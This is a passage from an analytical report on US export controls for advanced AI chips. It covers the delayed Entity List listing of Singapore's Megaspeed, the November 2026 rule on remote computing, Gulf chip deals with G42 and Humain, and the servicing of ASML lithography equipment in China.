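Until November 2026, exporters did not need an American licence to sell advanced AI chips to most companies in Singapore. Megaspeed, a cloud company there, became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China, but did not add it to the Entity List until 23 November 2026. By then other departments had supported the listing for months, and a scandal had made the company famous.

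### From suspicion to listing

Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company. By November 2025, it and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg figures cited in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

The main official account is a joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026). Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police. According to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), they interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, whom American authorities suspect of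 spying for China, an accusation Beijing calls groundless. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Unlike an Entity List entry, Nvidia's "no sell" decision did not bind other exporters. Chris McGuire, the former US official who criticised the H200 approvals, says that Megaspeed kept buying chips after the decision. *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article on the conservative American site RedState, reports that he also asked whether the ban covered two of Megaspeed's subsidiaries. The joint statement addresses neither point.

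In October 2025 Senator Tom Cotton asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to investigate Megaspeed, which the department was already investigating. The company was still not on the Entity List on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). BIS added Megaspeed 13 days later, about 17 months after BIS agents had visited the company.

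### Who decides, and who can stall

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can list a company if it has reasonable cause to believe, "based on specific and articulable facts", that the company is involved in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved (*Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List*, 2024). A prosecutor has to meet a much higher standard to prove a crime, so a listing can normally come well before a trial.

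The End-User Review Committee decides whether to list a company. Its members come from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Under the export regulations, any member agency can propose a company, and a majority vote is enough to add it. Commerce chairs the committee and circulates the proposals. The members should then vote within 30 days, unless they all agree to wait. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to two higher committees and finally to the President. If the decision is to list the company, BIS publishes the rule that puts it into effect.

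On 13 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that the Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had for months favoured listing Megaspeed. But Commerce "has the pen", he said in an interview reported in The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*.

The Trade Representative has no seat on the committee. If the Treasury took part, it could have formed a majority of three out of five with State and Defense. Without the Treasury, State and Defense would have had two votes out of four and needed Energy's vote for a majority. The committee does not publish its votes, so outsiders can't tell whether it ever voted on an earlier proposal. Commerce, which chairs the committee and publishes the rules, could have caused the delay by not circulating a proposal or by not issuing the rule. The other departments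 could have taken the dispute up to President Trump, so either they did not press it that far or it stalled at a higher level too.

### Commerce's defence and other explanations

Commerce says in its defence that it found the suspicious activity itself, opened the case and sent agents to Singapore, and that those agents followed procedure. But the joint statement doesn't mention the Entity List, as a law firm points out in The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), so it doesn't explain why the company stayed off the list.

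The criminal investigation could explain some of the delay. RedState cites a *New York Times* report that the Justice Department asked the Commerce agents to pause their work. Prosecutors often want other agencies to hold back so that a suspect does not learn what investigators know. But Megaspeed had known about the investigation since June 2025, when the agents interviewed its chief executive. A listing would have revealed little more, because BIS can give its reason in one sentence.

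A wider halt in listings explains more of the delay. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 29 entries in October 2025, 19 of them in China (*Additions to the Entity List*, 2025), then added none for more than 13 months. The Korea Times cites a Reuters report from June 2026 that the United States had held off listing the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT. BIS is unlikely to have lacked enough evidence against every possible target for over a year. Officials may have wanted to avoid upsetting relations with Beijing, although the Commerce Department has not given this as a reason.

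Some members of Congress suspect that Nvidia influenced the case. According to RedState, the company's top lawyer contacted the Commerce investigators in August 2025 after they had declined to meet him. He told them that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had led him to believe Nvidia could talk to them. The *New York Times* reported that Lutnick had resisted tighter limits on Nvidia's more advanced chips, and Democrats have opened an inquiry into the company's influence. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that Trump has since backed Lutnick. None of this shows that Nvidia caused the delay, and a supplier under investigation has legitimate reasons to contact the investigators.

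Congress was also pressing for a decision. Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of delaying restrictions despite repeated warnings, in a letter of 15 November reported in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The Republican senator Pete Ricketts proposed the MEGA Act, which would have immediately required a licence for exports to Megaspeed, with a presumption of denial. It would also have given Commerce 30 days to decide whether to list the company, as Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026) describes. Ricketts promoted the bill on 20 November, and Commerce listed Megaspeed three days later. He welcomed the decision but wrote that the department still had to explain to Congress "why this took so long", in a post quoted in Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026).

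The timing suggests that publicity mattered more than new evidence. Commerce may have learned something in November that it has not disclosed, but its published reason is based on a risk it had been investigating since 2024. In the model, the main problem was the chance of action, q, which stayed low until inaction became embarrassing, rather than the chance of detection, p.

### What remains unproven

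The listing does not establish that Megaspeed sent chips to China. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), a blog post that quotes the rule, notes that the rule refers to a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion and does not say that any occurred. The Justice Department has announced no charges against Megaspeed, and the joint statement does not identify which regulations the company may have broken.

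Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said there was "no evidence" of illegal exports to China, and in November 2026 it hired an American law firm to review its compliance and inventory its processors. A full inventory would be useful evidence if outsiders could see the results, but the company is paying for the review.

Singapore's police have also investigated, but did not find enough evidence that Alice Huang had made false statements in buying servers, according to the Hong Kong news report *美商務部聯手司法部查Megaspeed 澄清調查遭拖延傳聞* from HK01. They concluded that she had deliberately given false information to play down her role in the company, and issued a stern warning. Singapore has barred her from entering while it continues to investigate Megaspeed and six other people.

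RedState reports that Singaporean investigators held her passport for eight months while they sought American help tracing server shipments, and that two people familiar with the case described US cooperation as limited. If so, the country best placed to inspect the company's records lacked information that the United States might have supplied.

Even a complete inventory would not settle every question about Megaspeed, because the company rents out computing power and a Chinese customer can use a server that never leaves Malaysia. Moving a restricted server to China without a licence breaks American export law, but the rules on such rentals were much less clear before November 2026. BIS now claims that some earlier arrangements were unlawful, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls BIS's assertions "contestable".

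The Straits Times reports that five of the seven listed companies are Megaspeed's parent company and subsidiaries, and that another, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese company Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with one of those subsidiaries. Months before it judged Apex too risky to supply, BIS had approved Alibaba itself to buy 75,000 chips under the January rule.

### Smuggling prosecutions

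The government has acted against other suspected smugglers. According to the joint statement, prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged 17 defendants in six investigations that together involve billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. RedState notes that the departments did not identify any of the 17 as a Megaspeed defendant.

Even $2 billion would buy about 67,000 chips at the $30,000 price assumed earlier, not far below the roughly 80,000 licensed chips that Nvidia appears to have sold to China in the quarter to October 2026. If the allegations are true, smuggling was a substantial source of supply. But the statement reports only that the 17 people were charged, not whether any were convicted or sentenced. It also claims that monetary penalties have increased 18-fold since the Biden administration, but this figure covers all export control cases, and the statement does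 not give the underlying amounts.

Prosecutions punish people but may do little to stop other companies from supplying the same buyer in the meantime. An Entity List entry can stop them, so delaying it until after a criminal case has begun removes much of its value.

### Does the listing cover chips made in Taiwan?

TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan, so the listing matters only if American law reaches goods made abroad. "Foreign direct product" rules extend export controls to some foreign goods made with American technology. The Footnote 4 label applies an especially broad rule of this kind to a listed company. Mondaq's *The Trump Administration Targets China, Iran, And Pakistan* (2025) reports that BIS used the label in March 2025 for 12 companies, including two Chinese makers of AI and advanced computing chips. BIS did not use the label for Megaspeed or the six others.

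McGuire argues that without Footnote 4 the listing will have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy Nvidia's AI processors. He thinks the omission could be an oversight or a deliberate choice to narrow the restrictions. According to Gulf News, BIS spokesman Thomas Wackman rejects this reading and says that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made.

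Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains the legal basis for the BIS position. A separate foreign direct product rule for advanced computing already covers Nvidia's and AMD's best chips worldwide, and BIS kept that rule when it changed the regulations on 19 November. Morrison Foerster agrees that the rule still applies worldwide. Because the chips already fall under American jurisdiction, the listing means any sale to Megaspeed requires a licence and makes BIS likely to refuse one.

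BIS has the stronger argument about advanced chips, but McGuire's objection is still persuasive for less powerful processors, networking chips and other equipment made abroad. Megaspeed may be able to keep buying these, which could help it run the hardware it already owns and can keep despite the listing.

Malaysia's response may therefore matter more to Megaspeed's existing business. Its trade ministry said it would advise all data-centre operators in the country not to provide the seven companies with infrastructure, space or services. Advice is weaker than a ban, but an operator that ignored it would risk trouble with both governments.

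### The new rule on remote computing

A week before the listing, the government released a broader rule, which took effect on 19 November. In an unusual announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent's department had therefore helped write a rule that the agency he was criticising would have to enforce.

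The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that the supplier knows will provide large amounts of computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The bureau will review applications case by case, so the rule does not ban supplying these data centres outright.

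The threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The 758th chip crosses the threshold, raising the total from 11,984,824 to 12,000,656. At $30,000 each, 758 chips would cost about $23 million. Megaspeed's reported imports were worth roughly 200 times as much, though they would have included other hardware too.

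BIS counts data centres that share work as a single system. If a company provides 400 H100s to Chinese customers from one building and 400 from another linked to it, the total is about 12.7 million TPP and the company needs a licence. With future chips that each have twice the H100's TPP, the company would reach the limit at 379 chips. Like the old limits on supercomputers, this one will apply to smaller installations as chips get faster, unless BIS raises it.

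BIS has licensed direct sales of 75,000 chips from a single manufacturer to several Chinese companies, about a hundred times the number of H100s that would trigger the new requirement. The two policies are consistent if BIS trusts a buyer in China bound by the January conditions more than an unlicensed arrangement abroad.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos a website shows its users. BIS does not consider these a comparable security threat. The exemption spares online retailers and social media companies, but the same processors that recommend videos can also train a language model. To tell the uses apart, someone would have to examine what the processors are running, as with the computers Britain sold to the Soviet physics institute.

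### What suppliers and data centres must do

Chip suppliers bear the main duty. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier should keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese or other restricted owners directly or indirectly control those customers. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, the supplier must resolve that warning sign before going ahead.

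"Knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking obvious questions. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also covers remote computing used to train or supply models for the restricted companies. A data centre cannot avoid the rule by handing over the finished model instead of access to the chips.

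The duty continues after delivery. If a Malaysian company bought 2,000 H100s for local customers and later agreed to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, it would need a licence for the change, even though the chips had not moved. A supplier that ships chips without a licence has to warn buyers about this requirement. The rule resembles a consent right in a nuclear agreement, but a change in a rental contract is harder to notice than a shipment of spent fuel, and checking thousands of customers would strain BIS's small inspection staff.

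Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". A slow review could therefore penalise an operator that applied promptly. Shipments already on their way can qualify for a 30-day grace period.

### Five more countries and an American exemption

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion through these countries unusually high. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), about 40 countries already faced such a requirement, and the commerce secretary can add more after consulting other officials. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a separate licensing requirement for the United Arab Emirates.

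A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States does not need a licence under the five-country requirement if the supplier reports the transaction. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. The exemption covers only that requirement, so the worldwide rule on remote access would still apply if Microsoft's data centre provided more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

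The exemption means BIS doesn't have to review sales to large American companies that it can investigate and punish in the United States. But it gives those companies a commercial advantage over local competitors that may have done nothing wrong. Host governments have reason to object, but BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

Malaysia has so far responded by increasing its own oversight. Its government has issued advice about Megaspeed and plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Singapore has agreed to keep consulting the United States about the investigation.

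Industry lawyers have focused on the rule's burdens and uncertainties. Morrison Foerster says the 12 million threshold and the method of combining linked data centres are important points for companies to raise with BIS. Holland & Knight warns that some chip designers in countries such as Israel face immediate disruption, because another part of the rule tightens the checks on the companies that make their chips. BIS put the rule into effect before taking public comments, which it will accept until 19 January 2027.

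Companies and foreign governments have reason to think that objections can work. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. That May, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November rule formally abolishes that system and replaces it with narrower requirements. These are already in force, so opponents now have to persuade BIS to relax them or to grant licences generously.

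## How do buyer governments bargain over the terms for AI chips?

The United States wants to sell AI chips to countries such as Poland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but wants to keep those chips away from China. In January 2025 the Biden administration set common terms for such buyers, with numerical caps and detailed security requirements. The Trump administration abandoned those terms four months later and bargained with governments separately, asking for investment as well as security. The Emirates did best, and since July 2026 the Emirati government and two Emirati companies have been able to import the most advanced chips without a licence.

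### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have required

The *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), issued by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), divided the world into three groups. Companies from 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips with little more than a signed promise about how they would use them. Buyers in Macau and in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could expect to be refused. Every other country could get licences fairly easily up to a cap, beyond which BIS would refuse further licences.

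The cap was a TPP of 790 million per country for 2025 to 2027. In Nvidia H100s, that was

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

A government could double its cap by giving Washington security assurances. The rule also had separate allowances for small orders and for data-centre companies that BIS had vetted.

| Allowance outside the 18 partners | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders by one buyer, per year, with no licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
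| One country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| One country whose government gave assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| One vetted company in one country, by the end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| The same company in 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

A vetted company could eventually hold more than six times its country's basic cap, and its chips did not count towards that cap. But a company from outside the 18 partners could qualify only if its government had reached an arrangement with the United States, so any government that wanted a large data centre of its own had a strong reason to negotiate.

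The vetted companies would have had to stop relying on advanced chips and networking equipment from China, cut any ties to Chinese military or intelligence bodies, and account for their chips twice a year. An outside assessor would have certified their cybersecurity annually. They would have needed windowless server rooms, procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, and either round-the-clock patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. They would also have needed permission to train the most advanced AI models outside the United States and its 18 partners.

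The rule also limited how companies could distribute their AI computing power across countries. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), a vetted company from the favoured group could put no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside that group, and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside it. An American company had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

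Many of these ideas came from a voluntary scheme for data centres that BIS introduced in October 2024. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, operators in that scheme had to agree to on-site reviews, and BIS could ask their governments for assurances. The Diffusion Rule added the national caps, so a country that refused to negotiate would have had much more to lose.

### Who objected, and what repeal changed

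Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" on the day it came out, and argued that it would do nothing for American security. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) also quotes Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, as saying the rule would keep the technology from adversaries while sharing its benefits with partners. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later argued that the caps would push customers in the middle group towards Chinese suppliers. Both companies stood to lose sales, but Smith's prediction could still be right.

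Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 partners. Poland, which was left out, and the European Commission both objected. Goods move freely within the EU's single market, so different terms for Germany and Poland would have been awkward to enforce as well as insulting to Poland.

On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the rule in November 2026 and stated that it had never been enforced, so nobody knows whether its conditions would have held. According to Holland & Knight, the repeal also ended the authorisation for vetted data centres.

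The May 2025 decision let Polish companies go back to buying chips without a licence. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia still had to bargain with Washington, because they were on an older list of countries that had needed licences for advanced chips since 2023.

### The Emirates: from assurances to licences

The main Emirati buyer is G42, a state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi. American officials had worried for years about its links to Chinese companies, including the equipment maker Huawei. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an agreement that the American and Emirati governments helped shape. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. The American government got this security commitment partly by letting an American company invest in G42.

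In May 2025 Trump visited Abu Dhabi and announced a far larger project, a campus of AI data centres that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. The Emirates also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, an average of $140 billion a year, or roughly a quarter of Emirati GDP.

According to press accounts at the time, the Commerce Department held back Nvidia's licences for months while it pressed Emirati investors to commit to American projects, and some officials also worried that chips would leak to China. The first licences, issued in October 2025, left out G42, but the department approved G42 in November. XTB's *رقائق «إنفيديا» ترسّخ مكانة الإمارات في الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an article on a broker's website, puts that approval at about 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips.

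The approval was not especially generous by the standards of the abandoned Diffusion Rule. An Nvidia Blackwell chip has a TPP of at least 36,000, so 35,000 of them come to about 1.26 billion. That is well above the rule's basic cap for a whole country, but below the 1.58 billion that a single vetted company could have held by the end of 2025. The main difference was that the rule's security terms were public, while the terms of G42's licence were mostly private.

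In January 2026 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, expected the first chips from the American companies Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras within two months. According to Ildenaro.it's *Tecnologia, per il campus di Abu Dhabi arrivano i chip di IA*, he said that the licences carried security conditions and that this was "not only a theoretical commitment". G42 said it had already put in place safeguards against diversion and unauthorised remote access.

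The Emirati ambassador to Washington announced the first delivery on 8 May 2026, almost a year after the campus agreement. Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026) quotes him as saying the campus's first 200 megawatts would come online "very soon". In late October, that capacity was still due sometime in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

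### How the Emirates escaped the licence requirement

The war with Iran improved the Emirates' bargaining position. The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, and the Emirates supported the campaign. In July, BIS moved the Emirates into a group it generally reserves for close allies. The Federal Register notice *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists the Emirates' help against Iran, their export controls, and their investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States as reasons. Freifeld (2026) adds in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the change created revenue opportunities for American technology companies.

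The July rule kept the licence requirement for advanced chips but exempted a list of approved recipients. The list includes Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, and eight American companies, such as Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. It also includes G42 and its cloud-computing company, Core42, but the approval for these two expires on 6 April 2027, after 270 days, unless they become American companies or BIS approves them again. BIS did not explain what a company would have to do to become American.

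Emirati companies, including state-owned ones, still need licences unless they get onto the list. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls the approval process "undefined", though the rule sets a 30-day deadline and requires the commerce secretary to consult the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The rule does not mention the Defense or Energy departments, which help review ordinary licence applications. Officials in those departments would have less opportunity to object to a buyer they distrusted or to ask for conditions.

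BIS usually writes conditions into export licences, but G42's new chips do not need a licence, so BIS also cannot use one to require a particular safeguard or report. General bans on weapons work and on supplying blacklisted parties still apply. The exemption may even have cancelled the conditions on chips G42 had already licensed, since licence conditions normally lapse once BIS stops requiring a licence for the same transaction. A separate agreement between the two governments could preserve those conditions, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing it.

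The November 2026 rule on remote computing left this arrangement largely unchanged. BIS was repealing the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which it had still been enforcing against the Emirates, so it named the country in a new requirement. Holland & Knight describes an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities. G42 can buy chips for itself without a licence, for example, but needs one to buy them for an unlisted Emirati bank. The exception includes two Emirati companies, whereas the exemption for Malaysia and four other countries covers only American ones.

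### Saudi Arabia still asks each time

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up Humain, its AI company, in May 2025. Like G42, Humain got approval that November for 35,000 Blackwell chips. The approval was announced while Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman was visiting Trump in Washington, where he also raised Saudi Arabia's American investment pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* reports that Humain led a $900 million investment in Luma AI, a Californian company that then planned to run its video software on Saudi computers, so the investment also brought Humain a customer.

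Humain received its first Nvidia shipment shortly before the new year, according to Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA*. The Emirates announced its first delivery more than four months later, so its larger investment pledge did not bring chips sooner.

Saudi Arabia did not get the Emirates' exemption. Semafor reports that Humain expects to need 400,000 chips over four years, so the November 2025 approval covered less than a tenth of that. The Commerce Department can ask for evidence of good conduct, or for more investment, before it approves the rest. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that Humain expanded its deal with Nvidia in October 2026 by 84 megawatts of computing capacity, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer.

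### Which conditions did anyone check?

The Gulf agreements combine security conditions meant to keep chips from China with commercial conditions that bring money and orders to the United States.

| Condition | Purpose | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| G42 removes Chinese equipment | Security | Company statements, but no published inspection |
| G42 prevents diversion and unauthorised remote access | Security | G42's statement that safeguards are in place |
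| G42 and Humain report to the Commerce Department | Security | None, since the reports are confidential |
| The Emirates and Saudi Arabia invest in the United States | Commercial | Many announced deals, but no published audit of the totals |
| G42 and Core42 become American companies or reapply | Both | Not due until April 2027 |

The public record contains promises and claims of compliance but no inspection results. American officials may have checked far more than they have disclosed. BIS keeps an export control officer in the Emirates, and Khaleej Times describes the safeguards as under "joint oversight" with the United States. The Commerce Department did visibly hold up licences over investment, which suggests it was willing to enforce the investment condition before delivery.

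But the investment promises are vague. Khaleej Times says the $1.4 trillion is for energy and manufacturing as well as AI, while The National's *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (2026) describes it as a commitment for AI infrastructure alone. The $1 trillion the Emirates is said to have invested already must include shares and fund holdings, because American statistics have put its direct investment at only tens of billions of dollars. A government could claim to have kept its promise by counting projects it was going to finance anyway.

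Single projects are easier to verify. Aleria, an Abu Dhabi company that is part of a conglomerate chaired by a senior member of the ruling family, had an agreement with Nvidia by March 2026. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) reported in August that Aleria's expansion included a new AI data centre in the United States. Anyone can see whether that data centre gets built, but its construction would not show who uses the 16,000 chips in Abu Dhabi.

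### Do generous terms keep buyers loyal?

Supporters of the Gulf deals argue that a country with easy access to American chips will follow American rules and avoid Chinese suppliers. Their best example is G42's promise to remove Chinese equipment. At a conference in Washington in May 2026, the Emirati ambassador said his country was "not hedging" and was "all in on American tech". His government wanted more chips at the time, which gave him a strong reason to say this.

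The argument also depends on what China could have offered. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year and would sell most of them in China. Humain alone wants twice that number. The share of American supply that a rival could replace (s in the earlier model) was therefore small, and Washington could probably have insisted on strict security terms without losing either buyer. Chinese supply may grow, which gives the United States some reason to win Gulf customers early, but not obviously a reason to stop licensing the sales.

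### Does a large cluster give the host more power?

Critics worry that the United States would find it harder to enforce its conditions once hundreds of thousands of chips are in the Gulf. The host government controls the land, the electricity and the police. If American companies run important services from Abu Dhabi, a cut-off or confrontation would hurt them too, so they would lobby Washington to avoid it. In the model, this lowers q, the chance that the supplier acts on a breach. The Biden administration evidently shared the concern, since its rule limited how much computing power a company could put in one country and required plans to prevent seizure.

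The clusters are still small. The National reports that Humain's 84-megawatt expansion involves about 27,000 chips. At the same number of chips per megawatt, the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus would hold about 64,000 chips, and the full five gigawatts about 1.6 million. The first stage would make the Emirates an important customer, but American AI companies could find it hard to do without the full campus, especially if it serves half the world's population, as its promoters intend.

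The United States would still have some leverage over a campus of that size. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so the host needs new ones to keep its customers. American companies will also run part of the campus. A government that seized the chips would get a large stock of ageing hardware and probably no replacements. Less visible breaches are more plausible, such as renting capacity to a Chinese customer that hides its identity, and American officials might hesitate to respond by disrupting services that American companies use.

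War also complicates inspections. Aleria's chief executive told The National that his company had first thought of building a single data centre, but companies in the region are now considering several smaller ones that could survive an attack. Spreading the chips out protects them from missiles but gives inspectors more places to visit.

South Korea gave up its French reprocessing plant while it was still waiting for an American loan and reactor. Saudi Arabia is in a similar position because most of its chip order has yet to arrive and still needs approval. The United States gave up much of this leverage over the Emirates in July 2026, before the campus had begun to operate. BIS can recover some of it in April 2027 if G42 and Core42 have to apply again. But if they become American companies first, BIS will find it easier to punish them for a breach but will have less chance to inspect them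 before the next chips arrive.

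## Do conditions on chipmaking equipment hold, and how does China press back?

A chipmaking machine needs its supplier's parts, software and engineers for years, so the supplier can still apply pressure long after delivery. American companies have had to withhold that help from China's most advanced chip factories since October 2022, but Dutch and Japanese companies have largely continued to provide it. China can apply pressure too, because Western manufacturers need its rare earths. In November 2025 the United States suspended one of its export rules in exchange for China suspending its newest rare-earth controls. Both suspensions were due to end a year later, but the two governments extended them to 10 January 2027.

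### What a factory needs after delivery

The most important machines in a chip factory are lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only manufacturer of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. It also supplies about 90 percent of immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the best older type, which shine longer-wavelength light through a layer of water.

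According to TrendForce, a market research firm, these machines need calibration, consumables, repairs, software updates and visits from engineers after they are installed. A supplier can therefore withhold the next visit or part, much as Russia can withhold the next load of fuel for Iran's Bushehr reactor. An AI chip needs much less from its manufacturer once it is running.

There is little public evidence on how long a factory could manage without each kind of help. Specialist maintenance has the clearest schedule. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) puts the interval at about six months for DUV machines and notes that ASML often does the work itself in China. A factory can stockpile spare parts, but nobody has published how long they would last. Losing software updates probably does the least immediate harm, because a machine can keep running its old software.

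Estimates of the effect of losing all these services together vary. *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), an article on the Dutch technology news site IO+, reports that Chinese factories' yields, the share of chips that work, would fall within 12 to 18 months, but gives no source. McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 approvals, wants a servicing ban. He told Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* (2025) that China "likely could not continue to operate" its DUV machines without ASML.

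In 2022, the American ban ended American maintenance at the advanced factories of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Three years later, McGuire found that SMIC's most advanced plant was still running and had expanded, which he credits to Dutch and Japanese tools and servicing. If he is right, a factory can survive losing one country's engineers while another country's keep coming, but the ban does not show what would happen if they all left.

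In early 2025, problems during annual maintenance and with newly installed equipment reduced SMIC's output of working chips for more than a month. Tom's Hardware's *China's premier chipmaker SMIC faces chip yield woes* suggests that SMIC's own engineers were doing work they weren't formally qualified to do. That is plausible, but maintenance can go wrong in any factory.

### How the Dutch government came to restrict ASML

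In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, and the first Trump administration began a campaign to stop the sale, Reuters reported in January 2020. The Dutch government blocked the sale in 2019, "at the last minute" and under heavy American pressure, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

The EUV ban appears to have held. In mid-2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML he was concerned that one of its EUV machines might have reached China, but he has published no evidence. In July the Dutch trade minister said his government was not investigating the claim. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reports that ASML knows the location of all 340 EUV machines it has made, including 26 decommissioned ones, and monitors them online. A smuggled machine would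 be of limited use, because its owner could not realistically ask ASML to service it.

Chinese companies bought older DUV machines instead. These can make advanced chips if the factory exposes the most detailed layers two, three or four times. This method, called multi-patterning, is slow and produces more defects. The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40 to 50 percent more than the equivalent at Taiwan's TSMC, and that as few as 20 percent of the chips SMIC makes with it work.

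The number of machines may not be the main limit on production. Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion DUV machines in 2024, and the American Enterprise Institute calculates that each could make at most 2.4 million exposures a year. That comes to

90 × 2,400,000 = 216,000,000 exposures

If an advanced wafer needs about 100 exposures, the machines could process roughly two million wafers a year. Huawei reportedly wanted 1.6 million AI processor dies in 2026, and dozens of dies can be cut from each wafer. The calculation assumes that the machines never stop and make nothing else, so the real figure must be much lower. But the calculation still suggests that banning only new sales would do little to limit Huawei in the short term.

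### Where the allies agreed and where they resisted

The United States imposed broad controls on chipmaking equipment in October 2022, without waiting for its allies. In January 2023 it reached an informal agreement with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict certain machines, but the three governments did not publish the terms.

Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of equipment in July 2023, without naming China as the target. In September the Netherlands did the same for ASML's NXT:2000i and newer immersion machines. Mint's *US-China tech war* quotes ASML executives as saying in January 2024 that they did not expect licences to sell these machines to China that year. They expected the company to lose 10 to 15 percent of its equipment sales in China.

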